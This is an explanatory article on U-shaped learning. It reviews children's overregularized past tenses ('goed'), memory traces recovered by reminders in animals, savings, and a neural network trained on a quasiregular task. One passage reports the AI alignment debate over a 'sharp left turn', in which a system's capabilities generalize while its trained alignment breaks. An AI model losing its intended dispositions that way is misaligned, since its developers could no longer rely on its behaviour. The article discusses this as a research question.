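# U-shaped learning and memory through reorganization: what children, animals and neural networks show about lost and recovered behavior

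## What is U-shaped learning, and what can happen to a behavior when the system beneath it changes?

A child learning English may say "went" at first, then "goed" for a while, and later "went" again. Psychologists call this U-shaped learning, in which a learner performs correctly, then worse for a period, then recovers. The name comes from the shape of the graph, where the share of correct past tenses falls and then rises as the child gets older. All three phases must occur in the same learner. A class of four-year-olds can make more errors than a class of three-year-olds even if no single child got worse.

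Most English verbs are regular and form the past tense by adding -ed, as in "walked". About 180 are irregular, according to *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990). Some change a vowel (come, came), some use a different word (go, went), and some don't change at all (cut, cut). Overregularization means applying the regular pattern to one of these exceptions. It happens in other languages too. Ziminiati (2026), in *Why Do Kids Say “Go-ed” Instead of “Went”?*, gives the Dutch example of "helpte" for "hielp" ("helped"). Children don't hear such forms from their parents, so they must be applying a pattern they have picked up. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, note that children say "comed" but rarely the blend "camed", and that they rarely treat a regular verb as irregular, as in "pang" for "pinged".

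The term describes a curve without specifying its cause. *U-Shaped development of Newtonian concepts* (2010), a paper on physics teaching, calls U-shaped development "an observation, not an explanation". It lists U-shapes in areas as different as vocabulary and object permanence (an infant's understanding that a hidden object still exists). It takes the lack of any obvious link between these areas as a sign that the U-shapes reflect something general about memory. That inference is weak, since several unrelated causes would produce the same list.

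Some definitions include a cause. Lancaster University's glossary entry *U-shaped learning* refers to the "unlearning" of earlier knowledge, which is probably wrong for the past tense. Marcus and colleagues point out that, contrary to textbook accounts, forms like "goed" coexist with the early correct forms rather than replacing them. The errors are also rare. *Overregularization in language acquisition* (Marcus, Pinker, Ullman and colleagues, 1992) reports a median rate of 2.5 per cent of irregular past tenses. Defining U-shaped learning by performance avoids assuming what happened inside the child.

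### Disposition, trace and reorganization

Saying "went" on one occasion is a behavior. It comes from a disposition, which is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of solubility. A sugar lump is soluble if it would dissolve in water, even if it stays dry. Similarly, a sleeping child can have the disposition to say "went". A test of a disposition therefore has to supply the right situation, and a failed test may only mean that the situation was wrong.

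A trace is the physical change that learning leaves in a brain, or the numerical change it leaves in an artificial network, whether or not it shows in behavior. Neuroscientists often call it an engram. Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023), in *Engram neurons*, distinguish two reasons why an animal may stop showing a memory. The trace may have degraded, so that the memory is no longer available, or the trace may still exist but the animal cannot currently access it. The distinction is old. Roediger (1985) recounts how Hermann Ebbinghaus, who founded the experimental study of memory in the 1880s, considered the case of someone who learns a poem by heart and cannot recall any of it half a year later. The failure to recall the poem does not show whether any trace of it remains.

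Reorganization here means a large change in the internal structure that produces behavior. When a caterpillar turns into a moth, an anatomist can see this change in the nervous system, but in children researchers infer it from behavior. McConville and Thompson (2012), in their lecture *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'*, report that child psychologists take the sudden rise in errors as evidence of "mental reorganisation", and Marcus and colleagues interpret the drop in performance similarly. If the errors are the only evidence of a reorganization, the child's recovery is fairly weak evidence that dispositions survive reorganizations.

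A memory trace can also move from where it first formed. Guskjolen and Cembrowski review studies, mostly in rodents, in which a memory first depends on the hippocampus (a structure deep in the brain) and after some weeks can rely on the prefrontal cortex, losing some detail in the process. They argue that rewiring among the neurons that hold a memory must destroy it past some tipping point, unless other connections take it over. The size of a reorganization alone therefore does not determine what happens to a learned behavior.

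### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

Suppose a learner has acquired a behavior and its internal structure then changes a great deal. There are four things that could happen.

| Behavior | Trace | Observation that identifies the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Persists throughout | Survives, in place or elsewhere | Trained learners respond correctly at every test, without further teaching; untrained learners do not |
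| Disappears, then returns because teaching continues | Weakened or lost, then built again | The behavior stays away if teaching stops |
| Disappears, but a cue or brief retraining revives it | At least part survives | A reminder too weak to teach a beginner restores the behavior |
| Disappears for good unless someone teaches it afresh | Erased | No reminder works, and relearning takes as long as first learning |

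When a behavior returns during continued teaching, its original trace may still have been erased and the behavior learned again. This makes the child's case hard to classify from the curve alone, because parents keep saying "went" throughout the period of "goed", and nobody could ethically withhold the word to see whether it comes back without teaching. The child still says "went" some of the time during that period, which favors a surviving trace.

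Claims that a behavior persisted also need some care, because an animal that responds correctly before and after a change may have lost the response in between. Experimenters often cannot test the animal during the change, for instance while it is inside a pupa.

Fruit flies provide a clear example of a behavior that disappears and then returns, although the flies lost it through ordinary forgetting and not a reorganization. Yang, Zattera and colleagues (2026), in *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila*, exposed flies to an odor for one minute while giving them electric shocks. The flies then avoided the odor, but 24 hours later the avoidance was undetectable. Two or three one-minute exposures to the odor in the training chamber, without shocks, brought it back. Flies that had gone through the same training without shocks showed no avoidance after these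 reminders, so the reminders themselves had not taught it. The reminders failed if the experimenters changed the lighting or removed the chamber's electric grid, so a test that didn't reproduce these details would have missed the memory.

The same experiments also located part of the trace in the mushroom body, the paired structure in the insect brain that stores associations between odors and outcomes. Six hours after training, when the flies no longer avoided the trained odor, Yang and colleagues found a weakened response to it in a pair of mushroom body output neurons that do not themselves steer the fly toward or away from anything. After the reminders, the difference disappeared from those neurons and appeared in others that do steer the fly.

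Experiments on rats with brain damage bear somewhat more directly on structural change. In *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering*, de Hoz, Martin and Morris (2004) trained rats to find an escape platform in a pool of water, then damaged part of the hippocampus, after which the memory was undetectable. They then reminded the rats with a platform, in some cases in the wrong place. The original memory returned equally well whether the platform was in the right place or the wrong one. A platform in the wrong place could hardly have taught the rats the old location, and separate tests established that the reminding produced no new learning.

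A behavior can also disappear because a competing response has grown stronger. In this case, called displacement, some or all of the original trace may remain. The best-known example is extinction. If an animal has learned to expect a shock after a tone and then hears the tone many times without the shock, its fear response fades. The response can return after time passes, after a shock without the tone, or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned. *The computational nature of memory modification* says it is widely accepted that older theories were wrong to treat extinction as unlearning. One interpretation is that extinction creates a second memory that competes with the first.

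### Savings

Ebbinghaus's answer to the problem of the forgotten poem was to relearn it and count. Savings are the reduction in training needed to relearn something, compared with learning it the first time. If *L* is the number of trials the first time and *L*ₜ the number needed after a delay *t*, then

savings = (*L* − *L*ₜ) / *L*.

A learner who needed 20 trials at first and 5 to relearn has savings of (20 − 5) / 20, or 75 per cent. Savings of zero mean the earlier training made no difference. In Ebbinghaus's data, savings after 24 hours were about 34 per cent, so relearning a list took roughly two thirds of the original time.

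Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, show that if each trial adds the same amount of strength to a memory trace, savings equal the fraction of that strength left after a delay. Suppose that recall first takes *L* trials and that a fraction *f* of the strength remains after the delay. The remaining strength is worth *fL* trials, so relearning takes *L*ₜ = *L* − *fL* trials. Savings, (*L* − *L*ₜ)/*L*, therefore equal *f*, however strong the memory was to begin with. In the example, three quarters of the trace’s strength survived.

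If early trials add more than late ones, savings of 75 and 50 per cent can't be compared as amounts. Another problem is that people get better at learning lists in general. Ebbinghaus knew this, so he practiced for a long time before he began to record. In an animal experiment, the equivalent precaution is a comparison group that gets the same handling and practice but not the specific training.

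Even genuine savings don't establish how much of the trace is intact. Fast relearning could mean that the old trace is whole and only needs unblocking, or that a remnant makes rebuilding quicker. Rosiles, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure*, tested these two explanations in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Strong shocks to one side of the body made the slug's defensive reflex last longer, an effect that mostly faded within a week. Two milder reminder shocks then revived it for at least a day, but only on the trained side; in untrained slugs the same shocks have only a short-lived effect. The researchers reasoned that rebuilding a trace should switch on the same genes as building one, but they found almost no correlation between the gene activity of new and revived memories (0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence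 interval from −0.12 to 0.20). They concluded that the slugs had failed to retrieve an existing memory. This is good evidence against a full rebuild, but they measured gene activity only once, a day after the reminder shocks, and might have missed a faster, partial repair.

Erasure is the hardest of the four outcomes to establish, because the evidence for it consists of tests that failed to detect a memory. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* explains that, in people, procedures such as returning to the original context can rescue a suppressed memory but not a damaged one. *Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda* describes an extinguished response in another sea slug that did not return at any test up to 72 hours after training. The researchers inferred that the memory was "severely weakened, or possibly erased", but acknowledged that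 an enduring memory might be undetectable. Their caution is reasonable, because a change of lighting was enough to make the reminders fail in flies.

### How a neural network is trained

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they usually start out random. To train the network, a researcher supplies examples, each pairing an input with the desired output. A formula measures the error, which is how far the network's output is from the desired one. The training algorithm calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error, then moves them all by a small step. It repeats this many times, and each pass through the full set of examples is called an epoch. Because every example uses the same weights, a change that reduces the error on one can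 increase it on another. The researcher may periodically save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint.

In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) trained networks on a small task that resembles learning the past tense. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct output follows a smooth wave, except in one narrow band, where it is 0.8 higher. The wave represents the -ed rule, and the band represents irregular verbs. The networks started from 20 random initializations and trained for 1,200 epochs on a fixed set of 256 examples, about 15 per cent of them exceptions. Sabatelli measured how far the network's output lay above the wave inside the band, where 0 means the network treats exceptions as regular and 0.8 means it gets them right. On average, this figure fell from about 0.65 to 0.43 and then rose toward 0.8, while the error on regular examples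 kept shrinking. The dip was deepest when exceptions were rarest.

Part of the success in the first phase may be an accident of the starting point. In that band the wave averages about −0.7, so a network that has learned nothing and outputs roughly zero everywhere already scores about 0.7. The one wave in the study that produced practically no dip is positive in the band, which fits this explanation. However, Sabatelli also reports some early reduction in error on the exceptions.

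The exceptions were still in the training set during the later recovery, so continued teaching may have produced it. Researchers can check this in networks, though not in children, by running two tests from the same checkpoint, saved at the bottom of the dip. In one, they continue training without the exceptions and see whether the correct outputs return. In the other, they measure savings by retraining the checkpoint on the exceptions and comparing how quickly it learns them with how quickly a fresh network does.

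The question has come up for AI because developers train systems to have dispositions as well as abilities, and some researchers fear that a system could lose the dispositions while keeping the abilities. Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that systems will at some point start to work really well far outside the settings they were trained in, and that their alignment will not carry over along with their capabilities. He calls this change the "sharp left turn", and in a follow-up post he described it as likely to break many of the alignment properties a system already has. Others argue the opposite, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, sets out both cases and ends up mostly pessimistic. If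 an abrupt internal change like this happened during training and a system stopped showing the dispositions it had been trained to have, it would matter a good deal whether they had been erased or only displaced.

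## How large is the drop in children's irregular past tenses?

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed that young children can form the past tense of verbs they have never heard. In such tests, an experimenter tells a child about a man who likes to "rick" and who did the same thing yesterday, then asks the child to finish the sentence "Yesterday he ...". Children readily answer "ricked". They often add -ed when given a real irregular verb, too.

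A few years later, Susan Ervin and Wick Miller reported from recordings of everyday speech that children often used a few irregular forms correctly before they began to overregularize. Ervin noted in 1964 that some children produced forms like "comed" before their first correct regular past tense. Marcus and colleagues trace the textbook account of U-shaped learning to remarks like these. In that account, the child spends a long time preferring "comed" to "came" or switching between the two at random, so accuracy on irregular verbs in general falls to 50 per cent or lower. Few researchers had checked this, because most wrote down the errors without counting the correct forms.

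### The count by Marcus and colleagues

The 1992 monograph *Overregularization in language acquisition* supplied the missing count, from 11,521 irregular past tenses in the transcribed speech of 83 children. The figures for individual children given here come from the 1990 version of the study, which covers 11,514 past tenses and 69 children. In both, the error rate is

error rate = overregularized forms / (overregularized forms + correct irregular past forms).

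Marcus and colleagues counted both "eated" and "ated" as overregularized. They excluded bare stems, as in "Yesterday I come", because they wanted to know which past form children choose when they mark the past tense. A two-year-old in the early phase who says "come" nine times and "came" once when talking about yesterday therefore has an error rate of zero. If bare stems counted as errors, as they do in another researcher's measure, the same child's error rate would be 90 per cent.

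Four children with long series of recordings have had most of the attention:

| Child | Irregular past tenses in the transcripts | Overall error rate | Error rate in the worst month | Correct uses before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2,823 | 2% | 6% | 424 |
| Sarah | 2,057 | 3% | 12% | 253 |
| Eve | 326 | 7% | 21% | 8 |
| Abe | 2,187 | 23% | 50% | Errors from the first recordings |

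Abe is an outlier. Among the 25 children with individual transcripts, several made no errors, and besides Abe, only Naomi (9 per cent) and April (13 per cent) had error rates above 8 per cent.

A low average error rate could still hide a deep drop. Marcus and colleagues point out that a child who made no errors for 28 months and then got 96 per cent wrong for a single month would average only 3.3 per cent. They therefore looked at each month separately and found no drop that deep. None of the four children stopped using the correct forms. Adam was still right 94 per cent of the time in his worst month, and even Abe was right half the time in his.

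Other data give higher rates. The psychologist Stan Kuczaj, who was Abe's father, recorded 14 other children in the 1970s and found an average error rate of 20.9 per cent, with eight of them between 26 and 40 per cent. Marcus and colleagues attribute these high rates to small samples, about 79 past tenses per child. Small samples make individual rates erratic, but they should raise some rates and lower others, so they don't explain a high average very well. In another collection, which covered 24 children, the rate was 10.2 per cent. The median of 2.5 per cent may therefore be towards the low end of the typical range.

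Experiments produce even higher rates. When Kuczaj asked children to complete sentences with irregular verbs, those aged three to four overregularized 29 per cent of the time, those aged five to six 49 per cent, and those aged seven to eight 1 per cent. However, the experimenter in such a test says the stem ("swing") just before the child produces the past tense, which may prompt the child to add -ed to it. Abe's everyday speech gives this explanation some support. Marcus and colleagues compared correct and incorrect uses of the same verb in the same recording, and found an adult had just used the stem before 10.4 per cent of the errors and 4.4 per cent of the correct forms. Kuczaj also asked children to judge sentences spoken by puppets. The children accepted many errors but favored the correct form in 14 of 15 comparisons.

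### Do children really get worse?

If the error rate is low, a child's early transcripts may contain no errors just by chance. At a true error rate of 4 per cent, the chance that 50 past tenses in a row are correct is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13 per cent. Roughly one child in eight would therefore seem to have a perfect early phase in a sample of that size, even if their error rate had never changed.

Marcus and colleagues applied this reasoning to the five children whose transcripts begin early enough. For a child with a constant error rate *p*, the chance of *n* correct forms before the first error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adam's overall error rate was 1.8 per cent, so his run of 424 correct forms had a probability of about 0.0006. It lasted from the start of his recordings, at 2 years 3 months, until he was almost three. Sarah's run of 253 had a probability of 0.0004. The other three children's runs were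 too short to rule out a constant error rate. The probabilities were 0.54 for Eve's 8 correct forms, 0.23 for Naomi's 16 and 0.15 for Allison's 30.

The decline also affected verbs that the children had already got right. Of the 23 verbs that Adam overregularized, he had earlier produced 15 correctly at least once. Sarah had done so for 15 of 26, and Eve for 3 of 9.

The probabilities for Adam and Sarah are probably too small, because the calculation assumes that every past tense is equally likely to contain an error. If a two-year-old's past tenses come mostly from a few very common verbs, which children seldom get wrong, a long correct run is less surprising. The scoring may also have lengthened the runs. For Adam, Eve and Sarah, Marcus and colleagues included verbs that don't change in the past tense, such as "put", and counted them as correct whenever the child was talking about the past.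 A child who says "I put it there" may be using the bare stem, as young children do with other verbs. Only a large bias could explain a run of 424, so Adam probably did get worse, but by only a few percentage points overall.

The recovery is slow. Adam's and Sarah's error rates showed no sign of falling by the time their recordings ended, soon after they turned five. The rate was 2.8 per cent in a separate sample of more than 300 first-graders and about 0.8 per cent in a sample of fourth-graders. Marcus and colleagues put the adult rate very roughly at 0.004 per cent, or one error in 25,000. Adam and Sarah surely recovered too, but their transcripts contain only the first two phases of the U, so the evidence for the third comes from other people.

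### What an overall rate can hide

Maratsos made the main challenge to these low figures in 2000, in *More overregularizations after all*. He accepted that overall rates are low, but argued that this is because a few very common verbs dominate them. Suppose a child's transcripts contain 900 uses of common verbs, with 1 per cent errors, and 100 uses of rarer verbs, with 30 per cent errors. The child makes 9 errors on the common verbs and 30 on the rarer ones, so the overall rate is 39 in 1,000, or 3.9 per cent. That is reasonably close to the rate for the common verbs but far below the rate for the rarer ones.

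Real transcripts are at least as lopsided. In Marcus and colleagues' counts for Abe, "say" appears 280 times in the past tense, with 3 errors. The 40 verbs he used fewer than ten times appear 152 times in total, and 89 of those uses, or 59 per cent, are errors. "Say" therefore counts nearly twice as much toward Abe's overall error rate as those 40 verbs combined.

Adam is a better test of the argument, because his overall rate was so low. Maratsos left out verbs like "put", along with "be", "do", "have" and "get", whose forms are hard to score. This alone raised Adam's rate to 3.6 per cent. The average rate was 54 per cent for the 22 of his 53 irregular verbs that appear fewer than ten times in his transcripts.

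Marcus and colleagues had set such rare verbs aside in several analyses, because a verb that appears once can only score 0 or 100 per cent. Maratsos replied that an average over 22 verbs is more reliable than the score of any one of them. This is true, but none of the 22 appears more than six times, so the figure of 54 per cent is still imprecise. Adam's errors would also not be a decline if he hadn't yet learned the irregular forms of these verbs. Maratsos therefore counted only what Adam said after his first correct use of each verb, and the error rate stayed high.

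Children may have gone through periods of frequent errors with common verbs too, which the recordings missed. Adam's recordings average about 45 minutes a week. If he talked for 40 hours a week, as Maratsos assumed, they capture about one fiftieth of what he said. Suppose that a child needs 50 uses of a verb to settle on the irregular form, and that the error rate falls steadily from 50 per cent to zero over those uses, averaging 25 per cent. The recordings would on average contain one of the 50 uses, and it would be correct three times out of four. A child could get through all 50 uses of a common verb in a few weeks. A researcher with these transcripts would probably see no errors and conclude that there had been no drop.

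This explains how a brief drop could escape notice, but it doesn't show that one occurred. The evidence for that comes mostly from Abe, who made enough errors for Maratsos to follow individual verbs over time. Of 15 common verbs, eight had a long period of errors that eventually faded, three never improved during the recordings, and three were almost always correct. Abe often got the remaining verb, "fall", wrong at first, but improved soon after he first said "fell". Maratsos reports substantial errors with "see", one of the eight, in its first five months, although its error rate over the whole period was only 3 per cent. Abe made only five errors with "see" in all, too few to tell how high the early rate was.

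### Recording more of what a child says

One remedy is to record more of a child's speech. Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, used 330 hours of recordings of one boy, whom they call Brian, between his second and fourth birthdays. They estimate that the recordings capture 8 to 10 per cent of his speech, compared with 1 or 2 per cent in earlier studies. The transcripts also include his mother's speech, so the researchers could count how often he heard each form.

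Brian produced 1,263 correct irregular past tenses and 107 overregularized ones, a rate of 7.8 per cent. When Maslen and colleagues left out uses of a verb after he had stopped making errors with it, the rate was 9.6 per cent. Either figure would put him among the more error-prone children in the earlier study, though far behind Abe. As with Adam and Abe, the rate depended heavily on how common the verb was:

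| Times Brian used the correct past tense in the recordings | Number of verbs | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 29 | 23.1% |
| 10 to 49 | 16 | 13.8% |
| 50 to 99 | 3 | 14.3% |
| 100 or more | 4 | 1.9% |

The middle rows support Maratsos most strongly. If a verb appears 10 to 49 times in these recordings, Brian probably used it 100 to 500 times in all, so lack of practice can't explain his errors with it. His error rates for his rarest verbs are well below Adam's 54 per cent, but the two are hard to compare directly. Brian was recorded more densely, so a verb that is rare in his recordings was rarer in his actual speech than a verb that is rare in Adam's recordings was in Adam's.

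Brian's errors also came and went. The first appeared at 2 years 5 months, after at most 19 correct irregular past tenses in the recordings. By the test that Marcus and colleagues used, a correct run that short would occur at least a fifth of the time even if his error rate had been constant. Over the next four months he produced 286 more correct forms, with only scattered errors. The errors became continuous from 2 years 10 months, and about a month later they peaked at 43.5 per cent in one group of seven recordings. That peak may come from about 10 errors in 23 uses, since the recordings from that whole month contain only 83 correct irregular past tenses. It is also the highest error rate in 50 samples, and the highest rate among many small samples usually overstates the underlying rate. Still, a sustained worsening after hundreds of correct uses is easier to see in Brian than in any of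 the earlier children.

Hein (2023) also found a low overall rate in a much larger sample. Of 103,590 past tenses of 38 verbs in transcripts, 97.2 per cent were correct. By Marcus and colleagues' definition, the overregularization rate was about 2.1 per cent. Most of the remaining errors were of other kinds, such as "did ate". The larger sample doesn't resolve Maratsos's objection, because the common verbs still dominate the total.

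### One general drop or many small ones?

Researchers distinguish a macro U-shape in the past tense, in which accuracy falls across most irregular verbs at once, from micro U-shapes, in which accuracy on individual verbs falls and recovers at different times. Many micro U-shapes could add up to a nearly flat overall curve, because only a few verbs would be at their worst at any moment.

Brian's "went" is the clearest micro U-shape in these studies. He first said "went" at 2 years 3 months, and his first recorded "goed" came at 2 years 10 months. By then the recordings contained 21 correct uses by him and 1,040 by his mother, which suggests he had heard the word about ten thousand times. Maslen and colleagues found 11 errors over six successive groups of recordings. His error rate was three in four attempts at its worst and had fallen to one in fifteen by the end. The errors lasted just under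 two months and did not return.

Other verbs followed different courses. Brian used "came" correctly 18 times before his first error with it, then kept making errors for a year. Maslen and colleagues found little sign that "come", "drive", "eat", "fall", "fly" or "throw" had recovered by the time Brian was nearly four. Accuracy on some verbs never drops. Abe used the past tense of "forget" 67 times without a mistake, and Maratsos could find no child on record who had overregularized it. He suspects that "forgetted" is too clumsy to say.

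Single verbs can also appear to show a U-shape by chance. If a child has a constant 10 per cent error rate on a verb and uses it 20 times, there is about an 85 per cent chance that the record will include a correct use, a later error and a still later correct use. Marcus and colleagues compared such patterns to a string of coin flips, and criticized researchers who counted any verb used once correctly and then once incorrectly as U-shaped. They also rejected the idea that each verb goes through a short period of always being wrong, because the same errors recurred over long stretches. Adam overregularized "feel" at 2 years 11 months and again at 5 years 2 months, and 24 of Abe's verbs had errors two or more years apart. This evidence rules out a brief, complete loss for those verbs, but not the longer period of mixed correct and incorrect forms that Maratsos claimed.

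There is also some sign that the errors began with a change that affected many verbs together. Brian's first errors with "go", "come" and "drive" all fall in the same group of recordings, when his errors in general became continuous, and Adam and Sarah both went from no errors to a low but steady rate. Any such change didn't affect all of Brian's grammar at once, since he began to overregularize plurals ("foots", "mans") three months before past tenses, and his plural errors became less frequent as his past-tense errors increased.

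Everyday speech therefore provides little support for the deep macro U-shape described in textbooks. Some children probably show a shallow one, with accuracy falling from nearly 100 per cent to the nineties. Micro U-shapes can be much deeper, but the record of "went" is unusually complete, and for most verbs the recordings are too sparse to distinguish a real dip from chance. Abe's recordings don't show the first phase, because he was already making errors when they began.

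Researchers still disagree about how often children make these errors once they know the irregular form. Marcus and colleagues regard them as rare lapses of memory, while Maratsos argues that for a time the child treats "comed" and "came" as equally acceptable. Brian used the correct forms hundreds of times while he kept making errors, which fits Maratsos's view better, but he is one child, and Adam, Sarah and Abe were not recorded as densely.

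## Why do children start saying "goed", and why do they stop?

Marcus and colleagues explain "goed" with a memory and a rule. The memory stores irregular past tenses one verb at a time, and its trace of "went" grows stronger each time the child hears the word. The rule adds -ed to any verb. When the child needs the past tense of "go", retrieving "went" from memory blocks the rule. If retrieval fails, the rule applies and the child says "goed".

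Such searches fail in adults too. Marcus and colleagues ask for the past tense of "shend", an old verb meaning "to shame". Most people would guess "shended", but it is "shent". Someone who has read "shent" once may well say "shended" two years later, because a single exposure leaves only a weak memory. A young child is in a similar position with many everyday verbs. The account also explains "wented", where the child remembers "went" but not that it is already a past tense.

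Children don't make the most errors at the youngest age, even though they have heard each form the fewest times then, so weak memory alone doesn't explain the errors. Marcus and colleagues propose that two-year-olds don't yet treat the past tense as compulsory, so they can say "go" when they can't remember "went". Once they learn that English requires a past tense, they say "goed" instead.

They also suggest that younger children search for a past tense less often. This would make errors rarer among all references to the past, but it wouldn't lower the error rate as Marcus and colleagues define it. If a child searches in 100 of 1,000 references to the past, finds the irregular form 96 times and fails 4 times, errors occur in 0.4 per cent of references but still in 4 per cent of past tenses. Adam's run of 424 correct forms makes more sense if his failed searches produced bare stems, which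 that rate leaves out.

On this account, the child's memory of "went" never has to weaken. It can grow stronger even while accuracy falls, because the change is in what the child says when they fail to recall it. Children keep saying "went" alongside "goed", which is evidence against an older explanation in which the new rule erased "went" and the child had to learn it again. Marcus and colleagues add that adults always prefer a past tense they have heard to one they could form by rule. If children share this preference, the rule would never remove "went".

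### Two acceptable forms

Maratsos agrees that children keep "went", but he thinks they also accept "goed" for a time, much as many adults accept both "dreamed" and "dreamt". The child has learned "went" from other people and can form "goed" by rule, and at first has no strong reason to reject either. Other people say only "went", so the child uses "goed" less and less as the evidence accumulates. On this account, "goed" partly displaces "went", but the memory trace of "went" again survives.

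The two accounts differ over what a child knows in the middle of the error period. Marcus and colleagues argue that a child who has learned "went" already knows that "goed" is wrong and says it by mistake, while Maratsos argues that the child hasn't yet settled whether it is wrong. Kuczaj's puppet experiment doesn't decide between them, because the children accepted many errors but usually preferred the correct form.

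### What predicts the errors

Marcus and colleagues looked for what predicts when the errors begin and which verbs they affect. Tense marking was the best predictor of when they begin. *Overregularization in language acquisition* reports that the first errors appear when children begin to mark regular verbs reliably and stop saying things like "Yesterday I walk". Irregular verbs show a similar pattern. At 2 years 6 months, Abe left 40.9 per cent of his irregular verbs unmarked when talking about the past, and his overregularization rate was 2.4 per cent. From the age of three, he marked all of them in the samples Kuczaj analyzed, and his error rate ranged from 4.2 to 45 per cent.

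The timing is less exact than this suggests. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, describe James Hoeffner's reanalysis of the recordings of Adam, Eve and Sarah. Marcus and colleagues had written that Adam's first error fell within three months in which his marking of regular verbs rose from 0 to 100 per cent. Hoeffner pointed out that it also fell within six months in which the figure rose from 24 to 44 per cent, and that the 100 per cent came from eight observations. Reliable marking took about a year to develop in all three children, and the date of the first error didn't reliably help to predict it. This gradual development is a problem for the idea that children discover the rule in a single moment. It is less of a problem for the retrieval-failure account, which can also work with a rule that children apply more and more consistently. Maratsos's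 account also fits the timing, because "goed" can't compete with "went" until the child can form it.

Children make fewer errors on verbs that their parents often use in the past tense. The correlation between a verb's parental frequency (on a logarithmic scale) and its error rate was −0.45 for Abe and −0.55 for 18 other children combined, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The history of English shows the same tendency. Of 33 Old English verbs that the linguist Joan Bybee traced, the 15 that are still irregular appear on average 515 times in a million words of modern text, and the 18 that became regular appear 21 times. Both accounts predict this effect of frequency, because hearing "went" more often would strengthen the child's memory of it and give the child more evidence against "goed".

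Children are also slightly less likely to add "-ed" to an irregular verb if it rhymes with others that change in the same way, as "sting" does with "swing" and "cling". The average correlation between errors and such rhymes across ten children was only −0.08, though it was negative for nine of them. Rhyming with regular verbs did not detectably increase errors (0.04). Marcus and colleagues concluded that irregular forms reinforce one another in memory, while regular past tenses are not stored there at all. Two correlations so close to zero are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. McClelland and Patterson cite a later experiment in which adults rated regular past tenses of invented verbs more highly if the verbs resembled a consistently regular group, such as the more than 300 verbs that end like "rush" or "laugh". Knowing whether one mechanism could produce both kinds of past tense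 would not tell us whether "goed" is a slip or a rival to "went", because a form produced by a rule can also compete with one retrieved from memory.

Abe provides the best evidence for Maratsos's view. He said "ate" in the first month of recordings, yet he took many months to stop saying "eated". If the cause were a retrieval problem, he should have had trouble finding words, but Maratsos found that he was fluent, did well on a vocabulary test, and marked the past tense more consistently than Adam or Sarah. Unusually, his regular and irregular past tenses also developed together. Adam and Sarah used irregular forms for months while producing few regular ones, so "went" may have been well established before "goed" became a serious competitor.

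Marcus and colleagues offer a different explanation of Abe's high rate. Adam and Sarah may have continued to leave up to 10 per cent of their irregular verbs unmarked, possibly because retrieval failed. If they had added -ed to those verbs, their error rates would have been up to ten percentage points higher, which would narrow the gap with Abe's 23 per cent but not close it.

Whether a child says the correct form or the error also seems to depend on how the two sound. Joseph Stemberger found that Abe tended to favor whichever form contained the vowel he used more often, which helps explain why he kept saying "comed" but seldom said "finded". This suggests that the two forms compete, although a common vowel might also make "found" easier to retrieve. Maratsos accepts that his opponents could save their account by supposing that retrieval takes hundreds of uses to become reliable, but he points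 out that the two accounts would then make the same predictions.

### The tolerance principle

Both accounts assume that the child has concluded that -ed applies to verbs in general, despite all the exceptions. The linguist Charles Yang (2018), in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, proposes an exact condition for this. Suppose a rule could apply to *N* different words, of which *e* are exceptions. The rule is productive, meaning that the learner extends it to new words, if and only if

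*e* ≤ *N* / ln *N*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 verbs, ln 100 is about 4.61, and 100 / 4.61 is about 22, so the rule can have about 22 exceptions. For 1,000 verbs, ln 1,000 is about 6.91 and the limit is about 145. The permitted share therefore falls from 22 to 14.5 per cent as the vocabulary grows. Only the number of different words matters, so "went" is one exception however often the child hears it.

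Yang derives the limit from the time it takes to find a word. Suppose a speaker without a rule searches a list of all *N* past tenses, from the most common to the rarest, at one step per verb. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third occurs a third as often, and so on. The verb in position *i* then takes *i* steps to reach and is needed with probability 1/(*iH*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*. Each verb contributes *i* × 1/(*iH*) = 1/*H* steps to the average, so the average search takes *N*/*H* steps, or about 19 for 100 verbs. With a rule, the list contains only the exceptions, but the speaker has to check all *e* of them before adding -ed to a regular verb. Since *H* is close to ln *N*, the rule saves time only if *e* is below about *N* / ln *N*.

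The English past tense narrowly passes the test. Yang counted 1,022 verbs in the past tense in about five million words of speech to children. Of these, 127 were irregular, which is below the limit of about 147 for that many verbs.

The vocabularies of individual children are harder to reconcile with the principle. Marcus and colleagues counted the verbs that had appeared in three children's recordings by the month before their first error. By that point the rule should already have been productive, or nearly so:

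| Child | Verbs recorded | Irregular verbs among them | Exceptions allowed (*N* / ln *N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 185 | 68 | 35 |
| Sarah | 121 | 53 | 25 |
| Eve | 62 | 28 | 15 |

All three had about twice as many exceptions as the principle allows. Recordings miss many rare verbs, which are mostly regular, but Adam would have needed about 340 regular verbs for the principle to allow his 68 irregular ones. His recordings contain 117, and an estimate by Marcus and colleagues that corrects for missed verbs gives 136. The counts also include verbs whose past tense the child may not have known, so some of the 68 may not have been exceptions for Adam yet. Yang acknowledges that children's vocabularies are hard to estimate, but reports that differences in vocabulary explained differences in how verb endings developed among several children he studied. He also suggests that learners may stop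 counting after a few hundred words. That would make the principle harder to satisfy for the past tense, because the most common English verbs are mostly irregular.

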